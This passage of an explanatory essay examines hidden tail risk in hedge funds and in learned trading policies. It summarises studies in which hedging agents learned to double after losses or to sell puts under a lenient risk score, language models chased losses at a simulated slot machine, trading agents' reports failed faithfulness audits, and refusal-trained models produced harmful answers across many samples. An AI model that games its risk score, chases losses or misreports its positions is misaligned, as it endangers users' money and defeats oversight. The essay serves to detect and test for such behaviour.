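Investors often take comfort when managers put their own savings into the fund. Suppose a manager owns a tenth of a $100 million fund and charges the other investors 20% of the return above the benchmark after five years. For simplicity, assume the benchmark earns nothing. An imitator who aims for 10% a year has a 62% chance of collecting about $11 million in fees, so the expected fee is $6.8 million. The options are fair bets, so the expected value of the manager's own $10 million does not change.

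Foster and Young show that such a stake does not change the ratio of the imitator's expected wealth to the skilled manager's, which is 62% in this example. They add that a manager can undo the stake by making opposite trades outside the fund.

The stake does expose the imitator to a 38% chance of losing $10 million. That could well deter someone whose savings are mostly in the fund, but not someone with ten times as much elsewhere. It also can't deter managers who believe in their skill and don't see the risk.

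The evidence on managers' stakes is hard to interpret. *Skin or Skim?* finds that hedge funds with more of their managers' money do better than other funds run by the same firm, because managers put their money into strategies that can't grow much and then limit new investment from outsiders. This suggests that managers keep their best opportunities for themselves, but it is weak evidence on whether a stake makes them more careful.

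### Disclosure

Foster and Young's result doesn't apply if investors know how the manager earns the returns. Anyone who saw Oz's positions would find 111 sold options and some Treasury bills. In their updated paper, Foster and Young (2008) conclude that skilled managers will have to prove their skill with something other than their track records. If they can't, imitators may drive them out, much as sellers of bad used cars can drive out sellers of good ones when buyers can't tell the difference.

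Disclosure works only if the list of positions is complete and honest, and the investor can work out what those positions would lose. Public filings may be incomplete. Agarwal, Ruenzi and Weigert (2017), in *Tail risk in hedge funds*, note that large American investment managers had to report each quarter the shares and options they owned, but not their short positions. Such a filing would show the puts a fund had bought for protection but omit the ones it had sold.

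### Do managers with option-like pay take more tail risk?

Agarwal, Ruenzi and Weigert offer the most direct evidence, from funds that invested mainly in shares between 1996 and 2012. Their measure of tail risk, which averaged 0.38, is higher when a fund's worst months coincide with the market's, and when the fund's losses in its worst months are large compared with the market's. They compared this measure with the delta of the manager's performance fee, which is how much the fee's value changes when the fund's value does.

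A one-standard-deviation increase in delta was associated with a 0.046 increase in tail risk, about 12% of the average. A one-standard-deviation fall in returns over the past year was associated with a larger increase, 0.076. The percentage fee alone did not predict higher tail risk. Two managers who both charge 20% can have very different amounts at stake, depending on their past returns and how much money investors have added.

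These are correlations, so they don't show that pay caused the risk. de Figueiredo, Rawley and Shelef (2013), in *Bad Bets*, come closer to showing a cause. They studied 3,845 hedge funds from 1994 to 2006 and used the fact that market movements affect some strategies more than others and can push a fund below its high-water mark through no fault of its manager. The average fund below the mark was 15% short of it, and at that distance risk-taking rose by 50% and returns fell by 2.3 percentage points. They estimate that about four fifths of the fall in returns came from bad risks and a fifth from reduced effort, at least for funds not too far below the mark. Managers very far below it took less risk than those at a moderate distance, apparently because even a successful gamble was unlikely to earn them a fee.

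Kazemi and Li's *Compensation Option, Managerial Incentives and Risk-Shifting in Hedge Funds* also finds that managers increase volatility when their fund is below the level at which it pays a performance fee, but that managers of small, young or less liquid funds do not.

Both studies are good evidence that option-like pay affects risk-taking in general, but weaker evidence about its effect on hidden tail risk. A manager well below the high-water mark needs a large gain to earn a fee, and small, steady premiums are unlikely to produce one quickly, so risk-taking in that position is closer to doubling after a loss than to selling insurance.

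Some evidence also favours such pay. *Role of managerial incentives and discretion in hedge fund performance*, by Agarwal, Daniel and Naik, finds that funds perform better when the manager's fee has a higher delta, the manager owns more of the fund and the contract has a high-water mark. Better incentives may well lead to better work, but part of the better performance could be payment for bearing rare losses. The 2017 study found that the funds with the most tail risk earned 4.68% a year more than those with the least, after adjusting for seven common risk factors.

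The 2017 measure may also miss the most deceptive funds, because it relies on returns from the previous two years. It would have given no useful warning about Oz, whose returns are steady until the fund fails in a year when shares do very well.

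## Inspecting positions and running stress tests

To find a loss like Oz's before it happens, a reviewer first asks why the strategy makes money, then works out what its positions would lose in market moves that the track record may not include.

### What the gains pay for

Somebody pays for every steady gain, and the manager should be able to say who it is and why they keep paying. Buyers of puts pay the seller to take on crash risk. A skilled forecaster profits from other traders' mistakes and should be able to explain what those mistakes are. If the manager would earn the income even with no opinion about the market, it is probably a premium for bearing some risk, and the reviewer needs to find out which risk.

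The next step is to find out who bears the rare loss. The manager often bears little of it, and it may fall on the investors, on clients who can end up in debt, or on a bank that has lent to the fund.

The reviewer then needs a full list of positions, preferably from the broker or custodian, since Allianz's managers altered the risk reports that investors saw. For options, the list should include the number of contracts, strike prices, expiry dates and the broker's margin terms. Totals can mislead. For example, a fund that has sold 100 puts with strikes 10% below the market and bought 100 with strikes 40% below has a net position of zero puts, but almost no protection against a 30% fall.

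### Fifteen puts on a million dollars

Suppose an index stands at 5,000 and a fund with $1 million sells 15 three-month puts with a strike price of 4,500. Each put covers 100 times the index. With implied volatility of 20% and an interest rate of zero, the Black–Scholes formula gives a price of $3,562 per put. The fund collects about $53,000, or 5.3% of its capital, and would owe $6.75 million if the index went to zero. A more cautious fund with the same capital sells two puts and could pay the full loss even if the index went to zero.

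According to Cboe's *Overview of Margin Requirements for Options*, the margin works much as it did for Lo's fund, except that the seller must add the put's current price instead of subtracting it. The rest of the margin is 15% of the index, minus the gap between the index and the strike price, with a minimum of 10% of the strike price. The margin for the 15 puts is $728,000 at the start, and the fund has $1,053,000 in cash, including the premiums.

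The table shows the effect of a sudden fall. It assumes that implied volatility rises at the same time, as it usually does.

| Fall in index | Implied volatility | Cost to buy back one put | Loss with 2 puts | Loss with 15 puts | Margin for 15 puts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | $3,562 | 0 | 0 | $0.73 million |
| 5% | 30% | $16,924 | 3% | 20% | $0.95 million |
| 10% | 40% | $35,845 | 6% | 48% | $1.55 million |
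| 20% | 60% | $79,497 | 15% | 114% | $2.09 million |

After the 10% fall, the index is at the strike price. If it stayed there until expiry, the fund would owe nothing and keep its premiums. But its broker now requires about $500,000 more than the fund has, so the fund must buy back eight puts for $287,000. If the market then recovers and the other seven expire worthless, the fund still ends up 23% down.

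The margin call can also limit the fund's losses. If the index then falls by 20%, the fund loses 79% of its capital, but it would have ended in debt if it had kept all 15 puts. The cautious fund gets no margin call in any of these cases.

Testing price and volatility separately would miss the danger, because only the combination wipes out the fund. The larger seller loses 73% of its capital in the 20% fall if implied volatility stays at 20%, and 47% if implied volatility rises to 60% but the index doesn't move.

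The reviewer should also test falls of 30% and 40%, even if the record contains none that large, because the seller of a put with a strike price 25% below the market owes nothing at expiry after a 20% fall. The test should include large rises too, as Oz's fund shows.

The broker's approval doesn't replace this work, because the broker may test only smaller price moves. Some accounts use portfolio margining, which Cboe's *Portfolio Margining* says bases the requirement on the largest projected loss across several price scenarios. An old Cboe rule proposal, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change*, used scenarios for the largest US share indices that ranged only from a 6% rise to an 8% fall. The 15 puts lose about $150,000 in an 8% fall with implied volatility unchanged, but $1.14 million in the last row of the table.

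### Working backwards from ruin

A reverse stress test starts with a chosen loss and asks what would cause it. The fund with 15 puts is ruined when buying them back would take all its cash, which happens at about $70,200 per put. Several combinations of price and volatility would do this:

| Implied volatility | Fall in index that ruins the fund |
|---|---|
| 20% | 24% |
| 40% | 22% |
| 60% | 17% |
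| 80% | 9% |

The reviewer can now consider how plausible each combination is and look for smaller events that would trigger the first margin call. With implied volatility at 30%, a 6% fall is enough to do so. The S&P 500 fell by about that much in the two trading days that destroyed LJM.

Bank supervisors use the same method. For its *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), the European Central Bank asked 110 banks to devise a geopolitical crisis that would cut their main capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points. A 3-point loss is slightly larger than the typical loss in past European banking crises, but well short of ruin. The banks could not assume any new government support. About a quarter of them included a conflict in the Middle East, while others chose trade disputes, cyberattacks or a wider war in Ukraine. A single scenario written by the supervisor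 would have missed much of this variety.

Some banks needed far larger economic shocks than others to reach the target. The ECB points out that a bank that needs a larger shock may be unusually safe, or its model may not be sensitive enough to shocks. A reviewer who gets a reassuring result from a fund's model should check it by repricing a few large positions independently. Reverse stress testing doesn't give the probability of the events it finds, so the reviewer still has to judge which ones matter.

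### When only returns are available

Many investors never see the positions. They can still compare a fund's returns with those of a simple options strategy, using a regression such as

fund return = a + b × market return + c × put return + error.

The put return is the return from buying an index put at the start of each month. The regression finds the values of a, b and c that best fit the fund's past returns. If c is negative, the fund has behaved like a seller of puts. With c at −0.01, the fund gains 1% in a month when the put loses its whole value, and loses 9% when the put rises to ten times its purchase price. The intercept, a, is the part of the return that the factors don't explain, and investors often treat it as skill.

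Agarwal and Naik (2004), in *Risks and Portfolio Decisions Involving Hedge Funds*, compared hedge fund returns with those of option strategies and ordinary holdings of shares and other assets. They found that many share-based hedge fund strategies had payoffs like those from selling puts on the market index. An analysis based only on the average and variance of returns would miss that risk. Their result is good evidence that put-like risk is common among such funds, and merger arbitrage shows that a fund can have it without trading options.

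The method is weakest when markets have been calm. Suppose every put in the sample expires worthless, so the put return is −100% each month. A fund with a = 0 and c = −0.01 then earns 1% a month before any market effect, the same as a fund with a = 1% and c = 0, and no regression can distinguish the two, however many months the sample contains. If a few puts pay out, the estimate of c depends almost entirely on those months.

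The factor may also use the wrong option. *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments* notes that Agarwal and Naik used only options 1% out of the money. A fund that sells puts with strikes 20% below the market may lose little in the modest falls that make the 1% options pay off. *Gamma Trading Skills in Hedge Funds* (2018) warns that fixed option rules may not suit funds that change what they trade.

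*The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments* tests strategies with a wide range of strike prices and amounts of leverage, which covers more of what funds might be doing. More than one of these strategies matches hedge funds' average returns before fees, but two strategies can match the same past returns and still lose very different amounts in a crash. A clearly negative c is a good reason to demand a fund's positions, but a c near zero after a calm period is weak evidence that the fund is safe.

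### What a regulator can see on Form PF

Even a summary of a fund's actual positions can leave out most of the risk. US private fund advisers above a certain size file a confidential report, Form PF, with the SEC. In *Form PF and Hedge Funds* (2016), Flood and Monin of the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research invented funds whose reports would look identical to see how much risk the form could miss.

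Each fund had $500 million, which it used to buy some shares, bet against others and sell 20 straddles. The researchers picked the shares and options at random, then adjusted the amounts until the answers on the form were the same for every fund, including the results for changes in share prices, interest rates and implied volatility. They calculated 12 versions of value at risk and CVaR for each fund, using market data from 2009 to 2013.

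A fund that doesn't regularly calculate value at risk doesn't have to report it. Among 25,000 funds that all reported the same figure, the riskiest was on average 42% above the median. Among 25,000 that reported none, the riskiest was 535% above the median, or more than six times the median. Without the options, that fund would have been only about 2.4 times the median.

These are the extremes of a large random sample, and most of the funds were much closer together. In the group that didn't report value at risk, the middle half of the funds spanned a range of only about 27% of the median. The study therefore shows how much risk the form could hide, but doesn't measure how much real funds hide. But a manager who wants to hide risk would aim for the extremes. The simulation may also understate the possible gap, because its data begin after the 2008 crash and exclude companies that went bankrupt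 during the period.

The straddles used strike prices close to the market. Puts far out of the money are even harder to see, because funds report the value of an option position after multiplying it by delta, which is how much the option's price moves when the index moves by one point. The 15 puts in the example have a delta of about 0.135 (ignoring the sign), so the fund would report about $1 million of exposure. Shares worth that much would lose about $200,000 in a 20% fall.

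Flood and Monin suggest making value-at-risk reporting compulsory, or collecting data on every position. US regulators have since moved towards collecting less. They adopted more detailed reporting requirements in 2024, but the SEC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026) delayed them until July 2027.

In April 2026 the SEC and CFTC also proposed raising the threshold for detailed hedge fund reports from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. According to official estimates cited in Mayer Brown's *SEC and CFTC Propose Sweeping Amendments to Form PF* (2026), the share of advisers filing those reports would drop from 26% to 9%, and the share of hedge fund assets covered would drop from 92% to 81%. That may be reasonable for monitoring the whole financial system, but it is less useful to investors in a fund the size of LJM, which was too small even for the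 existing threshold.

### How an inspection can go wrong

Reviewers tend to take their scenarios from recent history. *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (Haldane, 2009) shows how much this mattered before the financial crisis. In 2007, British banks had to test themselves against a one-in-25-year recession. The economy had shrunk by 1.4% in the worst of the previous 25 years, but over a much longer history the average contraction in such a recession was 3.8%. Haldane also estimated that a seller who priced puts on British shares using only the calm decade before the crisis would have charged about 45% too little for puts with a strike price at the market price, and nearly 90% too little for those with a strike price 50% below it.

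A harsher scenario doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone still has to estimate the losses it would cause. The Bank of England's 2021 stress test included a fall in global growth about seven standard deviations from normal. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) points out that this is far larger than the shocks banks typically use to calibrate their models.

Positions can also change between reports. Leeson's Nikkei position more than doubled in his last four weeks, so a monthly report could have missed most of the increase. Flood and Monin cite research that found patterns in hedge funds' risk within the month, consistent with managers reducing risk before they report. Daily position reports would make this harder.

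If a trader averages down, the reviewer must test the trading rule as well as the current holding. In the earlier example, the first share alone would lose 40 if the price dropped to 60, but the later purchases would raise the loss to 260.

In many models, trading can continue throughout a crisis. Suppose the fund that sold 15 puts promises to buy them back once it has lost 20%, which in the example happens after the market falls 5%. If the market closes 4% down and opens 10% down the next morning, the fund will lose 48% instead. The ECB found a related weakness in its test. Many banks planned similar rescue measures, which would work less well if they all tried them at once.

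Finally, managers may ignore a good test, as they did at LJM. Haldane recalls asking a group of banks why their stress tests were so mild. One banker replied that nobody had any incentive to show managers a severe test, because in a shock that bad, staff would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway.

Credit Suisse had lent heavily to Archegos, an American investment firm, and had warnings of the risk months before the firm defaulted in March 2021 and cost the bank about $5.5 billion. In August 2020 the bank calculated its potential exposure to Archegos at $530 million, against a limit of $20 million, according to Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021). Losses in the bank's stress tests had also passed 240% of their limit by mid-July 2020, and Archegos then broke that limit almost every week until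 it defaulted, according to the news summary *Key points of Credit Suisse Archegos postmortem*.

According to the PRA, the British bank regulator, senior managers knew about the breaches, and the response was to propose a temporary limit just for Archegos. A reviewer should therefore ask for records of the last few times a fund or bank exceeded its own limits, and check whether it reduced the position or raised the limit.

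## Checking whether training has produced a doubling or tail-selling policy

A list of positions shows what a learned policy holds today, but not what it will do after a loss. In several experiments, agents doubled after losses or took on tail risk without being told to. The clearest cases were agents that researchers were training to reduce risk.

### A hedging agent that learned to double

Someone who sells a call option usually offsets the risk of a rising market by holding some of the underlying shares. The standard method, delta hedging, keeps the number of shares equal to the option's delta. In deep hedging, a neural network chooses the number instead. Each day it takes in figures such as the share price, the volatility and the time left, and outputs a holding for the next day. When the option expires, the seller's shortfall is

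max(S − K, 0) − V,

where S is the final share price, K is the strike price and V is the value of the hedging portfolio, which started with the premium. A negative shortfall is a profit. Training repeats this over many simulated price histories and adjusts the network to lower a chosen risk score, such as the shortfall's CVaR.

*Enhancing Deep Hedging of Options with Implied Volatility Surface Feedback Information* (François, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) compares two agents trained to hedge a call option with a strike price of 100 and 63 trading days to expiry, on an index that started at 100. Both learned from 400,000 simulated histories to minimise CVaR at the 95% level. One agent could borrow without limit to buy the index, and the other could borrow at most 100. The table gives their results on 100,000 new histories.

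| Result | Borrowing limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | 0.440 | 0.715 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% | 1.294 | 1.242 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% | 2.502 | 2.622 |
| Mean squared error, gains and losses | 1.205 | 14.650 |
| Mean squared error, losses only | 0.241 | 0.327 |

The agent with no limit learned to increase its holding by several orders of magnitude after a loss, until it had recovered the money. Yet it scored 4% better on the training measure and earned 63% more on average, so a developer who compared only those two figures would have chosen the agent that doubles after losses.

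The doubling was far easier to see in the positions than in the losses. The worst 1% of results were only 5% worse than the other agent's, and about 98% of the much larger squared error came from gains.

The number of training runs may help explain why the agent's strategy did not fail during training. If each run contained one doubling cycle, with enough money for 20 fair bets, the chance of seeing no failure in 400,000 runs would be 68%.

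François and colleagues applied the borrowing limit in the network's last step, which reduces any holding that would need too large a loan. In their main comparison, a deep hedging agent trained with this limit on the same CVaR score lost an average of 1.266 in the worst 5% of cases, 30% less than ordinary delta hedging, and made a slightly higher average profit.

The researchers removed the value of that agent's portfolio from its inputs because the network learned better without it. This also makes doubling harder, since doubling depends on how much has been lost. It doesn't rule doubling out, because this network had a memory and might have inferred its losses from past prices.

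### When the risk score rewards speculation

An agent can still speculate within a borrowing limit. A second study, *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?* (François, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), kept the limit of 100 and varied the CVaR level used in training. CVaR averages the worst half of outcomes at a level of 50% and almost all outcomes at 1%.

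The agents again hedged a 63-day call with a strike price of 100. The researchers fitted the simulated market to daily S&P 500 returns from 2016 to 2020, and its volatility rose after prices fell. They tested each agent on 100,000 new simulated histories, measuring how much more it earned than delta hedging and how closely its holdings followed those of delta hedging.

| CVaR level in training | Average profit beyond delta hedging | Rank correlation with delta hedging | R² |
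|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.372 | −0.270 | 0.003 |
| 20% | 1.371 | −0.273 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 1.370 | −0.273 | 0.003 |
| 85% | −0.039 | 0.939 | 0.773 |
| 90% | −0.225 | 0.963 | 0.816 |
| 95% | −0.369 | 0.969 | 0.808 |

Agents trained at 5% and 10% had almost the same figures as the first row. An extra profit of 1.37 is large for an option that sold for 3.16, but it came with a very fat left tail (a high chance of extreme losses). Agents trained at 85% and above made small changes to ordinary delta hedging, giving up some profit to reduce the tail loss.

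The five agents trained at 50% or below earned nearly identical profits, which suggests that they all did the same thing. They probably borrowed up to the limit and held the index, which gains about 0.06% a day in the simulated market. The loan and the premium together would buy about 1.03 units of the index. Selling a call while holding one unit of the index has the same payoff as selling a put, so if the agents did this, training had taught them to sell puts in effect instead of hedging.

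A simple bet shows why the risk score led there. Suppose a bet gains 1 with 99% probability and otherwise loses L. Its CVaR at a given level is better than zero if L is below these values:

| CVaR level | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98 |
| 50% | 49 |
| 85% | 14 |
| 95% | 4 |

An agent trained on CVaR at 50% would accept a loss of 40 because the many small gains in the worst half of outcomes outweigh it, but an agent trained at 85% would not. CVaR scales with the size of the position, so an agent that accepts the bet will take as much of it as the borrowing limit allows.

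François and colleagues conclude that a suitable risk score prevents the speculation. Their results don't show where between 50% and 85% the behaviour changes, and that point would probably differ in another market. Even a level of 95% can miss much rarer losses, such as the disaster with a probability of 0.1% in the earlier insurance example.

### Training on prices without crashes

The simulated histories matter as much as the score, since an agent can't learn to avoid a loss that never occurs in training. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training the same kind of agent on different price histories. The agent hedges a changing collection of options held for clients. Each day it chooses what fraction of the standard delta hedge to hold, and it is trained to reduce its average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

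One group of agents trained on actual S&P 500 prices from 1996 to 2017, which include the crash of 2008. Another trained on simulated prices with constant volatility and no crashes. A third used a simulator with changing volatility, and a fourth used real index prices combined with option values from a formula. All four groups were then tested on actual prices from January 2018 to August 2023.

| Training data | Average exposure to the index | Tail loss compared with delta hedging |
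|---|---|---|
| Real index and option prices | −6.1 | 3.3% smaller |
| Real index prices, formula for options | −2.8 | 1.9% smaller |
| Simulated, changing volatility | −4.3 | 1.1% smaller |
| Simulated, constant volatility | +0.5 | 1.0% larger |

A negative exposure gains when the index falls. The agents trained on real prices had learned to hold some protection against a fall, especially after prices had already dropped, while those trained on constant volatility held almost none. Giving the constant-volatility agents the test period's volatility in advance didn't help, so low volatility wasn't the simulator's main fault.

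Over five training runs on real prices, the agents' tail losses were 8.9% smaller than with delta hedging in volatile falling markets, but 7.4% larger in calm rising ones. Someone who tested the agents only in a calm rising market would have rejected the ones that did best in a crash.

The overall advantage is uncertain because the test covers only one stretch of history. It was 2.5 points in the units used by Chen and colleagues, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to +8.1 after allowing for dependence between nearby periods. The crash-free agents stayed close to ordinary hedging and did not start selling protection. The study is therefore evidence that crash-free training can leave agents without a useful precaution, but it does not show that such training creates a hidden-tail strategy.

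Rare losses can be hard to learn from even when the training data includes them. *MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios* (2026) trains a policy to decide when to close sold options. Training starts from a policy learned from labelled examples, because trial and error alone is often unstable when a few bad events dominate the results.

### Language models at a slot machine

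Unlike the hedging agents, which learned from a score that measured their trading, language models learn mainly from text, but they can also chase losses. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 each to play a simulated slot machine. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so each dollar staked lost an average of 10 cents. A model could stop at any time, and stopping immediately had the best expected result.

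Each model played 1,600 games with the stake fixed at $10 and another 1,600 in which it could choose any stake from $5 to $100 each round. The games used 32 versions of the instructions.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed stake | Bankrupt, chosen stake |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% |
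| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% |

A model that chooses its stake can bet more than $10, which might explain the difference. Lee and colleagues therefore ran another experiment on LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, giving it one more freedom at a time.

| Rule | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds | Average stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake set at $70 | 2% | 18% | 1.0 | $67.80 |
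| Model picks one stake, up to $70 | 5% | 45% | 1.9 | $36.60 |
| Model picks each round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | 15.9 | $30.90 |
| Model picks each round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | 15.1 | $31.10 |

The model went bankrupt much more often when it could revise its stake, even though its average stake fell. Lee and colleagues attribute this to loss chasing, because the model chooses a new stake just after a loss. Gemini showed a similar pattern in another test with a $70 limit. It went bankrupt in 62% of games when it chose its own stakes, which averaged about $48, and in 20% when the stake was fixed at up to $70.

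Longer play is a simpler explanation that fits the figures at least as well. The models that could revise their stakes played for much longer, and a game that loses money on average will ruin almost anyone who keeps playing. When models could choose the stake, the share of their balance at risk rose by an average of 58% after a loss, whereas a strict doubler that had just lost a fifth of its balance would raise that share by 150%. The models therefore chased losses, but mostly by continuing to bet, without following a doubling rule.

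Telling the models the odds helped only a little. Among instructions of similar length, those that gave both the payout and the chance of winning were associated with bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower. Telling the models outright that the game lost money on average and that they should stop cut LLaMA's bankruptcy rate from 82% to 47% and Gemini's from 32% to 2%.

All six models are small or inexpensive, and much stronger ones are now in use, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The method is more useful than the percentages, because anyone can repeat the experiment on a new model in an afternoon.

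### What AI trading contests can show

Contests with newer models offer more realistic conditions but far fewer results. In the first season of Nof1's Alpha Arena, six models each traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 from 18 October to 3 November 2025. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max won with $12,231 and GPT-5 came last with $4,126. DeepSeek had been more than $13,000 ahead but finished with a profit of $489. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports a 63% loss for GPT-5, slightly more than the 59% implied by ForkLog's figures.

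Nof1 later ran four two-week contests in which eight models traded US technology shares. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of their capital.

Losing more than half an account in 17 days is strong evidence of excessive risk. We can conclude little from Qwen's 22% gain, because a model that takes the same risks can easily make that much by luck.

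*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured how much luck can affect returns. It covered 91 runs of six models across three periods of US share prices. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was 8.7 points. Across 26 leaderboard entries, the typical 95% interval for a Sharpe ratio was 3.9 wide, so a measured ratio of 1 would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about −1 to 3. No run showed significant skill after adjusting for exposure to the market and common investment styles.

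Wang's agents could only buy shares, with no borrowing or options, so the test prevented the worst forms of doubling and tail selling. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) allows more freedom. It had models bet on a simulated replay of the 2023–24 English Premier League season and told them to maximise the long-run growth of their money. Only three of 25 runs made a profit, and several models went broke in at least one run. The models had to bet on every matchday, but a penny was enough, so the rules didn't force them into ruin.

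The largest record comes from agents in actual use. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers 6,400 completed positions in leveraged cryptocurrency contracts, most of them with simulated money at live prices. Only 3.2% ended in liquidation, where the platform closes a position because its margin has run out, but these caused 74% of all losses. If liquidations were independent, a sample of 20 positions would contain none 52% of the time.

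In a four-day sample, these agents made money on only 41% of their trades, compared with 50% for ordinary traders on the same exchange. Their losses were concentrated in a few positions, but they lacked the steady gains that usually hide such losses.

### Signs to check in a policy's behaviour

Unlike an investor in a fund, a reviewer who can run the policy can test it in situations that have not happened yet.

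- **Change only the past results.** Show the policy the same market with a gain behind it, then with a loss. With a language model, rewrite the history and keep the balance the same. A doubler will take a larger position after the loss. Include losing runs longer than any in the test data, since some policies may start doubling only after several losses.
- **Relax the limits in simulation.** If the position grows every time the borrowing limit rises, the limit is controlling the risk and the policy is not.
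- **Score further into the tail than training did.** If a policy trained on the worst 5% of outcomes improves there but gets worse in the worst 1%, it may have moved its losses to where the score gives them little weight.
- **Compare how often it loses with how much.** *Autonomous AI Agents for Option Hedging* (2026) found that one learned hedger had the lowest frequency of losses in six of eight market samples, but in some samples a conventional method had smaller tail losses.
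- **Compare its positions with a simple strategy's.** A hedger whose holdings have nothing to do with delta hedging needs a good explanation, particularly if it is also unusually profitable.
- **Raise the volatility.** The typical agent studied by Barton and colleagues used five times leverage in calm and turbulent markets alike. Its chance of liquidation rose from 0.7% in the calmest sixth of cases to 4.3% in the wildest.

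The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for these checks. Barton and colleagues found that agents stated how far the price was from liquidation in 45% of their decisions to open a position, but their positions were the same size whether or not they stated it. Positions opened with such a statement ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for those without one.

*AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) audited 13 models trading Chinese shares, checking whether they reported their trades faithfully, had evidence for them and kept them consistent with the account. About 73% of 1,070 trading points failed at least one check, most often for lack of evidence.

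### Learned behaviour and intent

None of these findings requires an agent that wants to gamble or hide a risk. The hedging network turns market data into a number of shares, and training keeps the adjustments that improve its score. Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" to describe a pattern of betting, not a craving.

The researchers could also raise the stakes by changing the models' internal activity. In the two models whose internal workings they could access, they measured the difference in activity between rounds with bold bets and rounds with cautious ones, then added that difference while the model was choosing a stake. This identifies part of what drives the bets, but it doesn't show that the model is following a plan.

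Barton and colleagues make a similar distinction. They found that a separate, smaller model reading the same information predicted liquidations slightly better than a list of ordinary risk factors did. They warn against concluding that "the agent knew", because the prediction came from a different model and improved only once the text included the order itself. Much of the risk also came from settings users had chosen. Agents following one trading style at the highest frequency setting accounted for about 11% of positions but 62% of liquidations.

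Evidence of intent would look more like the case against Structured Alpha's managers, who altered reports to hide a risk that investors had asked about. For an AI agent, a reviewer could compare its reports with independent account records, or check whether it takes different positions when told it is under review. The audit by Liu and colleagues comes closest to the first comparison, but a missing reason for a trade can be a mistake as easily as a deception.

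A borrowing limit and a stricter risk score were enough to correct the hedging agents. If an agent misreported its positions, the reviewer would also need records that the agent can't change.

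## Testing a learned policy for failures too rare for ordinary trials

A reviewer may run a policy thousands of times and never see it fail. If it fails once in 10,000 runs on average, a test of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of finding no failures, yet a million uses would produce about 100. By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, which could still mean up to 3,000 failures in a million uses.

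The gap is easy to measure in language models because they pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get thousands of refusals and then a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked 313 harmful questions of five small models whose developers had trained them to refuse. For each question, the table compares a single answer built from the model's most likely words with 10,000 random answers.

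| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one try | Questions with at least one, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but the order reversed after about 1,000 answers per question.

### How far a self-driving car must drive

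Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a company that thinks one crash caused by its self-driving car would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth using only if it causes fewer than one crash per 100 million miles. Showing that it meets this standard takes about 300 million miles without a crash. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 30 miles an hour, day and night, would need more than 11 years to drive that far.

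Other estimates are far higher. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites one of hundreds of billions of miles. Much of the difference can come from which question the test is meant to answer. A test that allows no crashes is short but very hard to pass. A car that beat the company's standard by 20% would still have only a 9% chance of driving 300 million miles without a crash.

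To show that a car is slightly safer than human drivers, the company has to let some crashes happen and count them. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is roughly the American rate, and the car's true rate is lower by a fraction d. The distance that gives the company an even chance of showing, at the 95% level, that its car is safer is about

(1.645/d)² × 100 million miles.

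| True reduction in fatal crashes | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6.8 billion |
| 5% | 108 billion |
| 2% | 677 billion |

Measuring the rate of more common crashes takes much less driving. If human drivers injured someone once per million miles, 68 million miles would be enough to show a 20% improvement. But fewer injuries imply fewer deaths only if both have the same causes. A car could avoid most low-speed collisions and still fail to recognise a pedestrian in some unusual situation. The company may also update the software during testing, which would make the early miles evidence about a different policy.

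### Searching for failures with a learned predictor

Adversarial search looks for situations in which the policy fails, instead of testing it in random ones. A good policy provides very few failures to learn from, so Uesato and colleagues used earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often:

1. During training, record each starting situation, the version of the agent and whether it failed.
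2. Train a neural network on these records to predict f(x), the probability of failure from starting situation x.
3. Draw many situations at random, and run the final agent only in the one with the highest f(x).
4. Repeat with a fresh draw until the agent fails.

They tried this on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, it had to keep a human-like body standing and failed if the body fell. These are the median results for five agents in each task:

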